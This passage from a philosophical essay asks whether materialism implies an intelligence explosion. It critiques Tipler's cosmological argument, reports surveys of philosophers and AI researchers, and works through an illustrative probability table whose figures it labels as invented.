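3. An ordinary collapse would produce event horizons, boundaries that cut some regions off from signals sent by others. Tipler argues that these horizons would force the disorder of the universe down towards zero near the end, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So there can be no horizons.
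4. A collapse without horizons is extremely improbable unless something steers it. Intelligent life must therefore spread through the whole universe and do the steering.
5. Flesh and blood could not survive the heat of the collapse, so this life must consist of AIs and uploaded people.
6. So AIs and uploads will certainly exist.

The first step is standard physics. The second depends on one answer to a puzzle about black holes, but many physicists now prefer a different answer, that the information escapes as the black hole evaporates. If they are right, black holes are no reason to expect a collapse.

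In step 4, Tipler concludes that because the theory requires something wildly improbable, somebody will make it happen. This inference is not physics. The usual conclusion would be that the theory is wrong or incomplete.

The accelerating expansion of the universe makes the problem worse. Tipler answers that living things will use up so much matter for energy that the acceleration will stop and the universe can collapse. He therefore relies on intelligent life to cause the collapse while using the collapse to prove that there will be intelligent life.

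Even if all six steps were correct, they would not establish Lanier's conclusion. None of them requires the life that steers the universe to descend from humans, since another species could do it. Their only deadline is the end of the universe, billions of years away, and they do not require machines to improve quickly. A civilisation that took ten million years to develop superintelligence would fit Tipler's physics as well as one that took ten months. Tipler's further claim, that machines will be unable to destroy humanity because science has an ethical system built into it, is moral philosophy.

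### Surveys of philosophers and AI researchers

David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020. About 52 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32 percent rejected or leaned against it. When they asked some of the same philosophers what would happen to someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation, 54 percent said the person would die and just over a quarter said the person would survive. Even if everyone who expected survival was a physicalist, about half of the physicalists would not have expected people to survive uploading. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about an intelligence explosion.

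In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion in a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the roughly 300 researchers who received this question, just over half thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

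Grace and colleagues did not ask the researchers whether they were materialists. Many probably are, since they try to produce intelligence by engineering. If so, materialists in the field are divided almost evenly about an intelligence explosion. The researchers also answered before the developments of 2026, which may have changed many of their views. It would be hard to attribute any such change to materialism, because nobody learned anything new that year about whether the mind is physical.

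### A case of support without entailment

Invented figures can show how materialism might support the prediction without entailing it. Suppose that thinking machines have a 0.5 chance of arriving if materialism is false and a 0.95 chance if it is true. Suppose also that, once they arrive, the later steps together have a 0.3 chance, whatever the truth about the mind. Multiplying the two figures gives the chance that the human era ends in this way:

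| | Thinking machines | Later steps | End of the human era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism is false | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Materialism is true | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 |
| Materialism is true and the later steps are twice as likely | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| The machines already exist | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Materialism nearly doubles the chance, from 0.15 to 0.285, so it supports the prediction. But a materialist with these figures should still think it more than 70 percent likely that the prediction is false. Changing one's mind about the later steps can matter more than changing it about materialism. Someone who goes from certain disbelief in materialism to certain belief raises their estimate by 13.5 percentage points, while a materialist who comes to think the later steps are twice as likely raises it by 28.5.

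The bottom row applies to dualists and materialists alike. Once thinking machines exist, materialism can affect how likely someone finds the prediction only through the later steps. For example, even then, a believer who is confident that God would never let machines replace humanity might put those steps, and therefore the whole prediction, at 0.02.
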